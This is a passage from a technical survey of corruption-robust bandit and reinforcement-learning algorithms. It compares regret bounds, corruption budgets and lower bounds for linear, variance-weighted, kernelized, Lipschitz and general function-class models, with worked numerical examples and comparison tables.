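The best lower bound for the corruption term is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d. A fixed action set is a special case of a changing one, so the construction with nearly orthogonal actions still gives a lower bound of order √d·C∞, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 100 and C∞ = 1,000, the upper bound is 100,000 and the lower bound is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

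CW-OFUL cannot close this gap because it is deterministic. Drawing actions from a G-optimal design is enough when the action set is fixed, but that argument does not carry over directly to action sets that change between rounds. If only one action is available in some round, the learner cannot randomize, and the adversary knows which action to corrupt.

The 2025 and 2026 algorithms for unequal noise, described below, do not close the gap that Liu et al. left open in 2024, because their corruption terms are also at least of order dC. There is no gap when the largest deviation is the same in every round and the adversary does not react to the learner. In that case the squared measure C_sq,∞ equals C∞, and the randomized algorithm of Foster et al. achieves √d·C_sq,∞. For a permanent error of 0.01 in a model with d = 100, this bound allows a loss of about 0.1 per round, compared with about 1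 under the CW-OFUL bound. He et al. name the optimal rate for misspecified models as a goal for future work.

### Precise observations are also attractive targets

So far, the noise has been about equally large in every round. Kim and colleagues point out that it often varies in advertising, where one observation may be the click rate over a single page view and another the click rate over 100. If the true rate is p, the average over n views has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the second observation has one tenth the standard deviation of the first.

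The standard way to use noise variances is to weight each observation by 1/σ_t², where σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise in round t. Without corruption, this improves the main term of the regret bound from d√T to d√(Σ_t σ_t²). If σ_t is 1 in 100 rounds and 0.1 in the other 9,900, the factor after d drops from 100 to about 14.

The same weights multiply the effect of corruption by 1/σ_t². For the same action, a corruption of 0.1 in a round with σ = 0.1 shifts the estimate as much as a corruption of 10 in a round with σ = 1.

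Suppose a learner estimates one average from 100 observations with σ = 1 and 10 observations with σ = 0.1. An unweighted average has a standard error of 0.091, and corrupting a single observation by 1 shifts it by 0.009. With inverse-variance weights, each precise observation counts 100 times as much as each of the others, and the standard error drops to 0.030. But corrupting one precise observation by 1 now shifts the estimate by 0.091, ten times as much as before. Kim and colleagues warn that small variance does not mean the data are uncorrupted, since someone can manipulate a large batch of clicks as systematically as a small one.

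### A minimum value for the variance

Zhao and colleagues published the first method for linear contextual bandits that uses noise variances and tolerates corruption. It assumes that the noise never exceeds some R and that the learner observes an upper bound σ_t on the noise's standard deviation after each action. The method weights each observation by 1/σ_t², but replaces σ_t with (R + 1)/√d whenever σ_t is smaller. With R = 1 and d = 25, this minimum is 0.4, so an observation with σ_t = 0.1 gets the maximum weight of 6.25 instead of 100.

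The minimum applies equally to all actions, however unfamiliar they are. To protect itself, the learner must still enlarge its bonus in every round in proportion to the corruption, so the corruption multiplies the whole bound. For a known budget, the regret is of order

C_Z·(d√(Σ_t σ_t²) + R√(dT)),

where C_Z is C∞/(R + 1), with deviations taken as changes to the realized rewards. The second term comes from the minimum and does not shrink when the noise does.

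If the learner does not know the budget, it keeps about log T additional estimates. It updates the ℓ-th estimate in only about a 2^−ℓ fraction of the rounds, chosen at random, so the later estimates contain little corruption. In every round, the learner draws one of these estimates and considers only values of θ that are compatible with both it and the estimate from all data. If no such value exists, the learner moves on to the next estimate. The factor C_Z in the bound then becomes C_Z², so the bound is sublinear only if C_Z grows more slowly than T^(1/4).

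### Capping the weight instead

Yu, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption-Robust Variance-aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-tailed Rewards*, obtained an additive corruption term. Their method divides the prediction error in each round by a scale that increases with σ_t, but also with the budget and the uncertainty about the action. Kim and colleagues, in 2026, instead multiply the usual inverse-variance weight by min(1, ασ_t²/s_t) when rewards are linear. Up to constants and logarithms, both give an observation the total weight

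min(1/σ_t², α/s_t), with α = √d/C.

This weight replaces the 1 in CW-OFUL's weight with 1/σ_t². Each observation gets its inverse-variance weight, capped at α/s_t, which does not depend on the noise.

Suppose a learner in one dimension has already collected observations with a total weight of 10,000, so that its uncertainty about an action of size 1 is 0.01, and that α is 0.1. The cap on a new observation's weight is then 10. An observation with σ = 1 has weight 1, so the cap does not affect it. Observations with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 would have weights of 100 and 10,000, but the cap reduces both to 10. A corruption of 1 in the round with σ = 0.01 would shift the estimate by 0.5 without the cap, but shifts it by about 0.001 with the cap.

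The cap limits the influence of each unit of corruption to α, whether the round is noisy or precise, so the corruption term is dC as in CW-OFUL. For the rounds below the cap, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_t s_t ≤ √(Σ_t σ_t²) · √(Σ_t s_t²/σ_t²),

where the last factor is at most about √d. The regret for linear rewards is therefore of order d√(Σ_t σ_t²) + dC.

Neither term can be improved much. Kim and colleagues prove that regret of order dC is unavoidable for every sequence of noise levels, provided T is large enough compared with dC. A learner that knows its observations are precise can reduce the noise term but not the corruption term, so when there is less noise, the corruption term becomes the larger one at a smaller C. In the example with 100 noisy rounds and 9,900 precise ones, this happens once C is above about 14. If all rounds had σ = 1, C would have to be above 100.

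These methods also depend on correct information about the noise. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the adversary may choose the noise level after seeing the action, but the learner observes that level correctly. This is plausible if a platform counts page views itself but gets reports of clicks or sales from someone it does not trust.

### Clicks and other nonlinear rewards

A click rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be linear in the features for all possible actions. Generalized linear models pass a·θ through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped logistic function, to obtain the average reward. The slope of the logistic function at click rate p is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the click outcome for a single page view. The platform knows how many page views each average contains but not p, so it cannot compute the variance of the average exactly.

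Yu and colleagues cover such models if the learner has an upper limit on the variance. Their bound multiplies both terms by κ, the inverse of the smallest slope that can occur. If click rates can be as low as 1 percent, κ is about 100. Kim and colleagues remove κ from the main term, which becomes

d√(Σ_t g_t·m_t),

where g_t is the known part of the variance (1/n for an average over n views) and m_t is the slope at the best available action. Their improvement requires that the slope does not change too abruptly and that the rewards follow the assumed distribution. The method of Yu and colleagues needs neither condition.

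The corruption term is still of order dκC in both cases. Kim and colleagues show that this reflects how their own algorithm behaves, not only a weakness of the proof. In their example, one ad has a click rate of 50 percent and the other a very low rate, say 1 percent. The adversary has a budget of 100 and erases every click on the bad ad during the first 2,500 rounds, an average of only 25 clicks. With probability at least ¾, the algorithm shows the bad ad in all 2,500 rounds and loses about 1,225 clicks.

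An adversary can promote a bad ad by erasing its clicks. The algorithm's estimate for the ad quickly moves to the flat end of the curve, where the algorithm treats each further observation as carrying very little information. The weights, which are small because of the budget, reduce this information further. The algorithm therefore remains so uncertain about the ad that the ad's optimistic estimate stays above 50 percent. It is not known whether another algorithm can avoid the factor κ, and the general lower bound is dC.

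### Noise with extreme values

If the noise itself can produce extreme values, the learner cannot simply clip every observation to a known range. Yu and colleagues require only that the noise have finite variance. They build on *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (2023), which handles uncorrupted rewards by replacing least squares with a smooth version of Huber regression. In Huber regression, the penalty for a prediction error grows quadratically up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, so a huge error affects the estimate no more than an error at the threshold.

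An adversary can get past the threshold by reversing the signs of ordinary rewards, which produces no unusual values. The cap on the weights limits this kind of corruption.

Tani and Futami also allow noise with infinite variance. They assume that the average of |noise|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, and at most ν_t^p in round t. For p = 2 this is the case of finite variance. The regret is of order

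T^((2−p)/(2p)) · (d√(Σ_t ν_t²) + dC),

if C is at least 1. With p = 1.5 and T = 1,000,000, the factor in front is 10. If ν_t is 1 in every round, the noise term is then 10,000d instead of 1,000d, and each unit of corruption costs 10d instead of d.

The factor T^((2−p)/(2p)) also multiplies the corruption term, because heavy-tailed noise requires a larger bonus. In the CW-OFUL analysis, rounds with reduced weight contribute βd/α to the regret. Tani and Futami increase β by this factor but leave α at about √d/C. The general lower bound of dC doesn't include the factor, so it may be possible to improve the corruption term when p is below 2. The noise term is not known to be optimal either. For p = 1.5, their bound grows like d, while the lower bound they cite grows like d^(2/3).

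They compared their method with that of Yu and colleagues in 10 dimensions over 5,000 rounds, with an adversary that reversed the signs of mean rewards until it had used up its corruption budget of 100. With finite-variance noise, the two methods had similar regret, but the new one ran several orders of magnitude faster because it updates its estimate once per round, whereas the older method solves a regression over all past observations each time. With infinite-variance noise, the older method's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption, while the new method's regret grew sublinearly with or without corruption.

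According to the abstract of the March 2026 preprint, the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the noise or the corruption. According to the more precise published abstract, the algorithm needs upper bounds on both.

### Weighted data, unweighted budgets

These methods all weight the data, but none weights the corruption budget by the noise level. He, Yu, Kim, Tani and their coauthors all limit the sum of the absolute changes to the observed rewards, Σ_t |c_t|. Zhao and colleagues sum each round's largest change over all available actions and divide the total by R + 1, which is the same in every round. A corruption of 0.1 therefore uses the same amount of the budget whether σ_t is 0.1 or 1. Under pure inverse-variance weighting, it would do far more damage when σ_t is 0.1, so the learner has to choose weights that prevent this.

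The table compares the bounds for linear rewards, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column uses d = 25, R = 1 and T = 10,000, with σ_t = 1 in 100 rounds and 0.1 in the others. The adversary's corruption totals 10 under both C and C∞, so C_Z is 5. Mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 20,000.

| Method | Noise | Weight of an observation | Budget | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
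| He and colleagues | No extreme values, one limit for all rounds | min(1, α/s_t) | C | d√T + dC | 2,750 |
| Zhao and colleagues, known budget | Bounded by R | 1/σ_t², at most d/(R + 1)² | C_Z = C∞/(R + 1) | C_Z·(d√(Σσ_t²) + R√(dT)) | 4,260 |
| Zhao and colleagues, unknown budget | Bounded by R | 1/σ_t², at most d/(R + 1)² | C_Z = C∞/(R + 1) | C_Z²·(d√(Σσ_t²) + R√(dT)) | 21,300 |
| Yu and colleagues | Finite variance | min(1/σ_t², α/s_t) | C | d√(Σσ_t²) + dC | 600 |
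| Kim and colleagues | Known distribution, such as Gaussian | min(1/σ_t², α/s_t) | C | d√(Σσ_t²) + dC | 600 |
| Tani and Futami | Finite p-th moment | min(1/ν_t², α/s_t), plus a minimum scale | C | T^((2−p)/(2p))·(d√(Σν_t²) + dC) | 600 for p = 2 |

Even with a known corruption budget, the 2021 bound is worse here than that of CW-OFUL, which does not account for differences in noise. At this level of corruption, making the corruption term additive improves the bound more than knowing the variances does. The later methods have both advantages, which reduces the bound to 600, of which 250 comes from corruption.

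## Corruption in kernelized bandits and general function classes

A kernelized bandit may have infinitely many features, so a corruption term such as dC has no direct counterpart, and bounds use the information gain γ_T instead. In this setting, d is the number of coordinates of x, such as the three settings of a robot's push, and B is an upper bound on the norm of f.

### What the norm bound allows

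Under a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, a function that is zero except for one peak of height h and width w has norm of order h/w^ν. With ν = 5/2, halving the width multiplies the norm by about 5.7, so a bound B on the norm rules out tall, narrow peaks. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2021) uses the fact that about (B/h)^(d/ν) separate peaks of height h fit into a d-dimensional domain. For the squared exponential kernel, only about (log(B/h))^(d/2) fit. With either kernel, a learner looking for one such peak has to check that many places.

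The squares of the learner's uncertainties about the points it samples add up to at most a constant times the information gain γ_T, which plays the role that the number of features plays in the linear case. The uncertainties therefore add up to at most order √(Tγ_T), which is also the order of the best regret without corruption.

For Matérn kernels, γ_T is at most of order T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension, with ν = 5/2 and T = 1,000,000, this is T^(1/6) = 10, and √(Tγ_T) is about 3,160. The standard bound on γ_T in 2020 gave 52, so regret bounds stated in terms of γ_T have tightened since then without any change to the algorithms.

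### A spike costs as much as a shift

The two main papers on corrupted kernelized bandits measure corruption differently. In Bogunovic et al. (2020), the adversary chooses a whole function c_t(x) before the learner draws its point, and the budget limits C∞ = Σ_t max_x |c_t(x)|. In Bogunovic et al. (2022), the adversary sees the sampled point before choosing the corruption, and the budget limits C, the sum of |c_t| at the sampled points.

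Suppose an adversary lowers the reward by 0.1 for 10,000 rounds, but only on an interval of width 0.01 around the best point. This narrow attack adds 1,000 to C∞. A uniform shift that lowers the reward by 0.1 over the whole domain for as many rounds also adds 1,000, although it leaves the ranking of the points unchanged. The shift adds 1,000 to C as well, but the narrow attack adds only 10 if 1 percent of the samples fall into the interval. C∞ therefore overstates the harm of a narrow attack, and both measures overstate the harm of a uniform shift.

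A learner can tolerate a uniform shift in every round. Bogunovic and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Kirschner and Krause for corruption that is bounded in every round and does not depend on the chosen action. Kirschner and Krause's method compares pairs of points, and its regret is similar to the regret without corruption even if the total corruption grows in proportion to T.

Two papers from May 2026 make it possible to treat smooth corruption separately. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, Iwazaki (2026) lets an opponent choose a new reward function f_t with norm at most B in every round, before the learner draws its point. An extension of Exp3 to kernels has expected regret of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 1. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*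 (2026) reaches essentially the same result with a nearly identical algorithm.

Setting f_t = f + c_t turns this into a result about corruption. As with Exp3.P for separate arms, measuring regret on the true rewards adds at most 2C∞, so the total is of order √(Tγ_T) + C∞, and the learner does not need to know C∞. This holds in Iwazaki's noiseless setting, and only if f + c_t stays within the norm bound. A moderate norm bound excludes a spike of height 0.1 and width 0.01, whose norm is of order 0.1/0.01^(5/2) = 10,000 when ν = 5/2.

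### From C√(Tγ_T) to Cγ_T^(3/2)

The 2020 algorithm for a known budget is GP-UCB with a larger bonus. Corruption can shift the prediction at x by at most C times the uncertainty about x, up to a constant, so the learner adds this amount to the bonus. The uncertainties of the sampled points add up to √(Tγ_T), so the regret is of order

C√(Tγ_T) + B√(Tγ_T) + γ_T√T.

Bogunovic and colleagues state this bound for C∞, but their proof uses only the corruption at the sampled points, so the bound also holds for C.

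The choice of measure matters when the learner doesn't know the budget. Their method for that case randomly picks one of several copies of the algorithm in each round. Like the model selection method of Wei and colleagues, it requires the adversary to choose the corruption before the draw. The regret is again of order C∞ times the regret without corruption, up to a logarithmic factor.

In 2022, Bogunovic and colleagues made the corruption term additive with RGP-PE, a phased elimination method that needs to know C. In each phase, the learner repeatedly selects the point with the highest uncertainty, but recomputes the uncertainties only after gaining a fixed amount of information. It recomputes them at most about γ_T times, so a phase contains at most about γ_T different points. In a phase of m rounds, the learner plays each of these points at least on the order of m/γ_T times and averages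 the rewards at each point.

Corruption can shift one of these averages by at most about Cγ_T/m. As in the early elimination method for linear bandits, the proof allows for the largest shift everywhere at once. Over m observations, this gives an error vector of length √m · Cγ_T/m = Cγ_T/√m. The error in a prediction is at most this length times the uncertainty, which is about √(γ_T/m) at the end of the phase. The product is Cγ_T^(3/2)/m. Since the next phase lasts about 2m rounds, corruption adds on the order of Cγ_T^(3/2) to the regret, and the total is

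√(Tγ_T) + Cγ_T^(3/2),

up to logarithms. For a linear kernel, γ_T is about the number of features, so the corruption term is the same as in the early linear method.

### How much corruption each bound tolerates

With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret bound above T is useless because regret cannot exceed T. The 2020 corruption term stays below T when C is below √(T/γ_T), and the 2022 term does when C is below T/γ_T^(3/2). The table gives these limits on C for one-dimensional inputs and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. For the squared exponential kernel, it uses the rate for γ_T that Iwazaki cites, (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d.

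| Kernel | γ_T | Limit on C, 2020 bound | Limit on C, 2022 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | T^(1/6) = 10 | T^(5/12) = 316 | T^(3/4) = 31,600 |
| Squared exponential | (log T)²/log log T = 73 | √T up to logarithms, here 117 | T up to logarithms, here 1,600 |

The squared exponential kernel describes smoother functions, so its limits grow faster with T. They are smaller than the Matérn limits at a million rounds only because powers of log T are still large. By these formulas, they overtake the Matérn limits after about 10¹⁵ rounds.

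For a general Matérn kernel, the limits on total corruption are T^(ν/(2ν+d)) for the 2020 bound and T^((4ν−d)/(4ν+2d)) for the 2022 bound. Both limits shrink as the dimension d grows. With ν = 5/2, the 2020 bound is useless even without corruption once d exceeds 5, because its term γ_T√T is then larger than T. The 2022 bound remains useful up to d = 9, but from d = 10 a total corruption of 1 makes it at least T.

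The 2022 method has the better bound but did not perform better in the paper's experiments. Bogunovic and colleagues tested it on a synthetic function and on the robot-pushing task, each with 100 candidate points, over 50,000 rounds and 10 trials. They used five attacks with budgets of 50 and 100. One lowered the reward of any of the three best remaining points to −1, and another reversed the sign of every reward.

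Unprotected GP-UCB had linearly growing regret under four of the attacks on the synthetic function and two on the robot task. Both robust methods withstood all five, but the 2020 method generally had lower regret. Both used bonuses well below what the theory requires, because the theoretical bonuses were too cautious. The paper suggests that the analysis of the 2020 method may be loose, or that the newer method's constants are large. In two trials with a later attack, the newer method ended up with a slightly suboptimal point.

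### Corrupted samples of any size

Ezzerg and colleagues limit only the number of corrupted samples. Their method gives full weight to observations within a distance L of a reference value and progressively less to those farther away. Without corruption, its regret bound matches that of GP-UCB. With a fixed reference value and a squared exponential kernel, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T as long as the number of corrupted samples grows more slowly than T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. A version that adapts the reference value to the data tolerates only about T^(1/7) corrupted samples, or about 7 for a million rounds.

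Clipping turns a limit on the number of corrupted samples into a limit on C, which gives a much better guarantee. It needs only upper bounds on the function and the noise, which the method with a fixed reference value also requires. After clipping, the learner can use the 2022 elimination method, whose regret under the squared exponential kernel grows more slowly than T for almost any number of corrupted samples below T, up to logarithmic factors.

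Ezzerg and colleagues corrupt few samples in their experiments, on the order of T^(1/3), or about 5 in 100 rounds. In one test, the learner tuned the training of an image classifier for 140 steps while an adversary crashed some of the runs, and each crashed run was scored as −2. The new methods and an older one that discards outliers handled the crashes well, but standard methods often avoided good settings.

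In a harder test with 36 parameters and 300 steps, the new methods did better than GP-UCB, but the other robust methods did worse than it. No method had converged on a solution by the end. Across the tests, the methods tolerated more corruption than the theory covers, and Ezzerg and colleagues attribute the gap to loose proofs.

### Making every sample read zero

Cai and Scarlett prove that deterministic learners cannot achieve a regret bound whose additive corruption term is only of order C, even without noise and with a known budget. The reward function has a single peak in one of M possible places. Whenever the learner samples a point x_t, the adversary uses |f(x_t)| of its budget to change the observation to zero. This uses almost none of the budget when x_t is far from the peak.

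As long as the budget lasts, the learner sees only zeros, so its sequence of points does not depend on where the peak is. To simplify, suppose the peaks have height h and do not overlap. At least half of the M places then get at most 2T/M samples each. Hiding a peak in one of these places for all T rounds takes at most 2Th/M of corruption. This is within the budget if h = CM/(2T), and the learner then loses h in almost every round, for a total of about CM/2. This is the kernelized version of hiding the best of d orthogonal arms, with M in place of d.

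Here, however, M depends on the height of the peaks. Under a Matérn kernel, lower peaks can be narrower, so more of them fit, but missing a lower peak costs the learner less. Combining h = CM/(2T) with M = (B/h)^(d/ν) gives regret of order

C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν))

for a fixed B. For the squared exponential kernel, the result is C(log T)^(d/2).

In the Matérn example with T = 1,000,000 and C = 316, the lower bound is about 3,160, ignoring constants. The corruption term is 10,000 in the 2022 bound and 1,000,000 in the 2020 bound. The lower bound does not rule out regret of order √(Tγ_T) + Cγ_T, which would correspond to the optimal rate for linear bandits.

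Cai and Scarlett limit the adversary by C∞, which equals C for a deterministic learner. If the budget limits C instead, their lower-bound argument also covers learners that draw their points at random, because it applies separately to each outcome of the draws. If the budget limits C∞, an adversary facing random draws has to erase the whole peak in every round. This uses Th of the budget, about as much as the learner loses, so the argument gives only a lower bound of order C∞.

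### Lipschitz rewards

Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, assume only that the average rewards of two points differ by at most the distance between them. Under this assumption, an adversary who moves the learner's action a distance r from the intended point changes the average reward by at most r, so the move counts as a corruption of at most r.

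Their method for a known C, Robust Zooming, makes the same allowance for corruption as elimination with separate arms, C/n after n samples of a point. The learner needs about 1/Δ² + C/Δ samples to rule out a region that is worse than the best point by Δ, which costs it 1/Δ + C in regret. The number of such regions is of order Δ^(−z), where z is the zooming dimension. In the worst case, z equals the number of coordinates, but it is only half of that if the reward falls off smoothly and quadratically around a single peak. Adding up the regions gives regret of order

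T^((z+1)/(z+2)) + C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1)),

up to logarithms. Kang and colleagues prove that the second term is unavoidable under C. It equals the lower bound for Matérn kernels with ν = 1 and z = d. This makes sense because a Lipschitz peak must be about as wide as it is high.

The table shows their bounds, without constants and logarithms, for one coordinate with z = 1, T = 1,000,000 and a corruption of 1,000 under the relevant measure.

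| Method | Measure | Budget | Regret for z = d = 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Zooming | C | Known | T^(2/3) + √(CT) | 41,600 |
| RMEL | C∞ | Unknown | (C∞^(1/3) + 1)·T^(2/3) | 110,000 |
| Robust Zooming with CORRAL | C | Unknown | (√C + 1)·T^(2/3) | 326,000 |
| Robust Zooming with EXP3.P | C | Unknown | (C^(1/3) + 1)·T^(3/4) | 348,000 |
| BoB Robust Zooming | C | Unknown | T^(4/5) + √C·T^(3/4) | 1,063,000 |

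RMEL draws its layers at random, so it relies on the adversary committing before the draw. The last three methods choose among copies of Robust Zooming with different guesses for C. CORRAL and EXP3.P are slow to run and give guarantees only on expected regret. BoB is fast, but its bound is useless in this example. The only lower bound under C∞ is of order C∞, or 1,000 here, and it is not known whether an algorithm can achieve an additive term of that order.

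Under a Matérn kernel with ν > 1, functions with bounded norm are Lipschitz, so Robust Zooming applies to them after rescaling. In the example with ν = 5/2 and C = 10,000, its regret bound is about 110,000, compared with 319,000 for the 2022 kernelized method. The part of the bound that doesn't depend on corruption is larger for Robust Zooming, but its corruption term grows only like √C. When corruption is high, the learner can therefore get a better guarantee by using only the Lipschitz property and ignoring any further smoothness.

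Kang and colleagues ran simulations with 50,000 rounds in one dimension and 60,000 in two, averaged over 20 repetitions. The total corruption was 0, 3,000 or 4,500. In one attack, the adversary lowered the rewards of all points within 0.2 of the best one, with probability ½ per sample, until they looked worse than the worst point. The standard zooming algorithm did well without corruption, but its regret grew linearly at both nonzero levels. RMEL was the most robust, although its guarantee does not cover adversaries that see the sampled points, as this one did. BoB Robust Zooming also had sublinear regret, although its regret bound is weak.

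### Distance from a function class

Some models are neither linear nor based on a kernel. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, start from an arbitrary class F of functions that the learner considers possible. The average reward f* that the learner observes may lie outside F. The corruption in round t is its distance from some fixed member f_b of the class at the context and action that occurred:

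ζ_t = |f*(x_t, a_t) − f_b(x_t, a_t)|.

For linear functions, the sum of these distances is C.

The formal definition requires the sum to stay within the budget for every possible sequence of contexts and actions. Ye and colleagues require this because they measure regret on f*, so errors on actions the learner never plays also matter. If f* is the same in every round, one possible sequence repeats the context-action pair with the largest error T times, so the budget has to cover the uniform measure C_ms. In a footnote on the MDP version, they add that bounding the sum over the sequence the algorithm actually chose is enough if regret excludes the corruption.

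Under this definition, the corruption is zero if an adversary replaces one member of F with the same other member in every round, because f_b can be the replacement. This is reasonable when the corruption represents model misspecification but misleading when it represents click fraud.

Ye and colleagues use the eluder dimension in place of the number of features. A new point is independent of earlier points if two functions in F can nearly agree on all the earlier points and still differ clearly on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of the ones before it. For linear functions, it equals the number of features up to a logarithmic factor.

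The algorithm gives less weight to uncertain observations, as CW-OFUL does, where the uncertainty is the amount by which functions that fit the past data can disagree about the new point. The regret is of order

√(T · dim · log N) + ζ · dim,

where dim is the eluder dimension, ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F closely. With linear rewards and d features, log N is about d, which gives the optimal d√T + dζ.

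A larger function class reduces the corruption but increases the dimension. Suppose rewards depend on 10 features and a linear model is off by up to 0.02. Over a million rounds, ζ is 20,000 and the bound is 10,000 + 200,000 = 210,000. If a quadratic model fits exactly, ζ is zero, but dim and log N rise to about 100 each, so the bound is 100,000. If the linear model were off by only up to 0.005, its bound would be 60,000, which is smaller than the quadratic model's.

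Uncertainty weighting also improves the corruption term for kernelized bandits. The proof for CW-OFUL still works if γ_T replaces the number of features, because reducing the weights of observations cannot increase the information gain. This gives regret of order γ_T√T + Cγ_T, up to logarithms. In the Matérn example with γ_T = 10, the bound is 10,000 + 10C, compared with about 3,160 + 32C for the 2022 elimination method. Weighting therefore gives the better bound once C exceeds about 316.

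## Measuring the distance between true and corrupted transitions

Papers on episodic problems measure the same change in transition probabilities differently. Suppose a router forwards each packet to router X or router Y with probability 0.5 each, and an adversary changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 in one episode. Depending on the paper, the corruption in that episode is 1, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.1H, where H is the episode length.

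### Counting episodes or adding up changes

The coarsest measure is the number of corrupted episodes. Lykouris and colleagues use it in their 2019 paper on MDPs, and *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) also uses it. A corrupted episode counts as 1 whether the adversary changes one probability by 0.001 or replaces every reward and transition.

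A related count is the number of times the MDP changes from one episode to the next. Lykouris and colleagues point out that a corrupted episode adds at most two such changes, one into the corrupted MDP and one back. But if an adversary keeps the same corruption in place for 5,000 consecutive episodes, the MDP still changes only twice.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the sizes of the changes instead. For episode t, they define

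c_t^r = Σ_h max_{s,a} |r_t(s, a, h) − r(s, a)|,

c_t^P = Σ_h max_{s,a} ‖p_t(·|s, a, h) − p(·|s, a)‖₁,

where r and p are the true mean rewards and transition law, and r_t and p_t are the corrupted ones. The ℓ1 distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, which is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in the router example. The true law is the same at every step, but the adversary may corrupt each step differently. At the first step, the maximum covers only the actions in the starting state, because every episode begins there. If the starting state is random, we can add an artificial state before it, so that tampering with the start becomes a change in a transition.

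Summing over episodes gives the totals C^r and C^P. The ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, which it reaches when they have no next state in common. An episode therefore adds at most 2H to C^P, so C^P is at most 2H times the number of corrupted episodes. The number of corrupted episodes can't be bounded in terms of C^P, because the changes in a corrupted episode can be arbitrarily small.

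Adding the distances over steps makes sense because small diversions accumulate. If an adversary diverts 10 percent of the packets at each of the first two hops, 19 percent are off course after the second, slightly less than the 20 percent sum. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, the ℓ1 distance between the true and corrupted distributions of the learner's state is at most the sum of the largest ℓ1 change at each earlier step.

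Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use almost the same formula for C^P, but they do not need a true transition law. They compute regret under the transitions that actually occurred, and compare these with whichever single law p′ gives the smallest total:

C^P = min_{p′} Σ_t Σ_h max_{s,a} ‖p_t(·|s, a) − p′(·|s, a)‖₁.

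Suppose an adversary diverts the same 10 percent of packets at one router in 7,000 of 10,000 episodes. Measured from the original law, the total is 7,000 × 0.2 = 1,400. The minimum is 3,000 × 0.2 = 600, measured from the corrupted law, because only the 3,000 untouched episodes differ from it. Jin and colleagues also assume that each state can occur at only one step, so their maximum at step h covers only that step's states, whereas the maximum in the 2021 formula includes states that the learner cannot reach at that step.

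If the adversary can corrupt only rewards, C^r is enough. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies this case with known transitions. It measures corruption as the expected sum, over episodes and steps, of the largest change in any loss. This total is at most HT. Each change is the difference between the random losses before and after tampering, rather than between their means.

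### Total variation and the expected next value

The total variation distance (TV) is half the ℓ1 distance, or 0.1 in the router example. It is also the smallest fraction of next states that an adversary must replace to turn one distribution into the other, which here means redirecting one packet in ten from Y to X. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe C^P as a total variation budget, but the formulas above use the ℓ1 distance, so C^P is twice the corresponding sum of total variation distances.

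Total variation also limits how much a changed transition can matter to the learner. Let V(s′) be the expected future reward from next state s′, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing p with p_t changes the expected next value by Σ (p_t(s′) − p(s′))·V(s′). This sum is largest if V is 1 at every next state whose probability rises and 0 at all others. Both laws sum to 1, so the total rise equals the total fall, and each is half the ℓ1 distance. Therefore

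max_{0≤V≤1} |Σ (p_t(s′) − p(s′))·V(s′)| = ½‖p_t − p‖₁ = TV(p_t, p).

The Bellman deviation that Wei and colleagues use combines this change with the change in reward. For episode t, their measure is

b_t = H · max_{s,a} max_{0≤V≤1} |r_t + Σ p_t(s′)V(s′) − r − Σ p(s′)V(s′)|.

For each state and action, the worst V can move the expected next value up or down by TV, so it can always add to the change in reward. The formula simplifies to

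b_t = H · max_{s,a} (|r_t − r| + TV(p_t, p)).

If the rewards stay the same, the Bellman deviation at a state and action equals the total variation distance. It doesn't depend on which next states are valuable, so diverting every packet to an equally fast router can count as a near-maximal corruption. The worst case over V is still useful in the analysis because learning algorithms apply the transition law to their own estimates of V, which can be wrong.

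The factor H makes b_t an upper limit on the change in any policy's value. To see this, we can replace the true MDP with the corrupted one step at a time. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, each replacement changes the policy's value by at most the largest |r_t − r| + TV, and there are H replacements. This argument allows for the largest deviation at every step, even if the adversary tampers with only one. Without reward corruption,

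½c_t^P ≤ b_t ≤ (H/2)·c_t^P.

The lower limit applies if the largest deviation is the same at every step, and the upper limit applies if only one step is corrupted. With ten hops, diverting 10 percent of the packets at a single hop gives c_t^P = 0.2 but b_t = 1.

The link between total variation and expected values is also useful when episodes never end. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study a learner that discounts a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With probability ε, an adversary replaces the learner's observed next state with any state it chooses. The distribution of observed next states is then within total variation distance ε of the true one.

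For each state and action, the learner averages the estimated values of the observed next states over a batch, without estimating the transition probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, true values lie between 0 and 10. For a value function in this range, ε = 0.1 can shift the expected next value by at most 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the episode length here. Corruption also affects a fixed fraction of all observations, so its total over T steps can grow like εT.

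### When a rare next state becomes common

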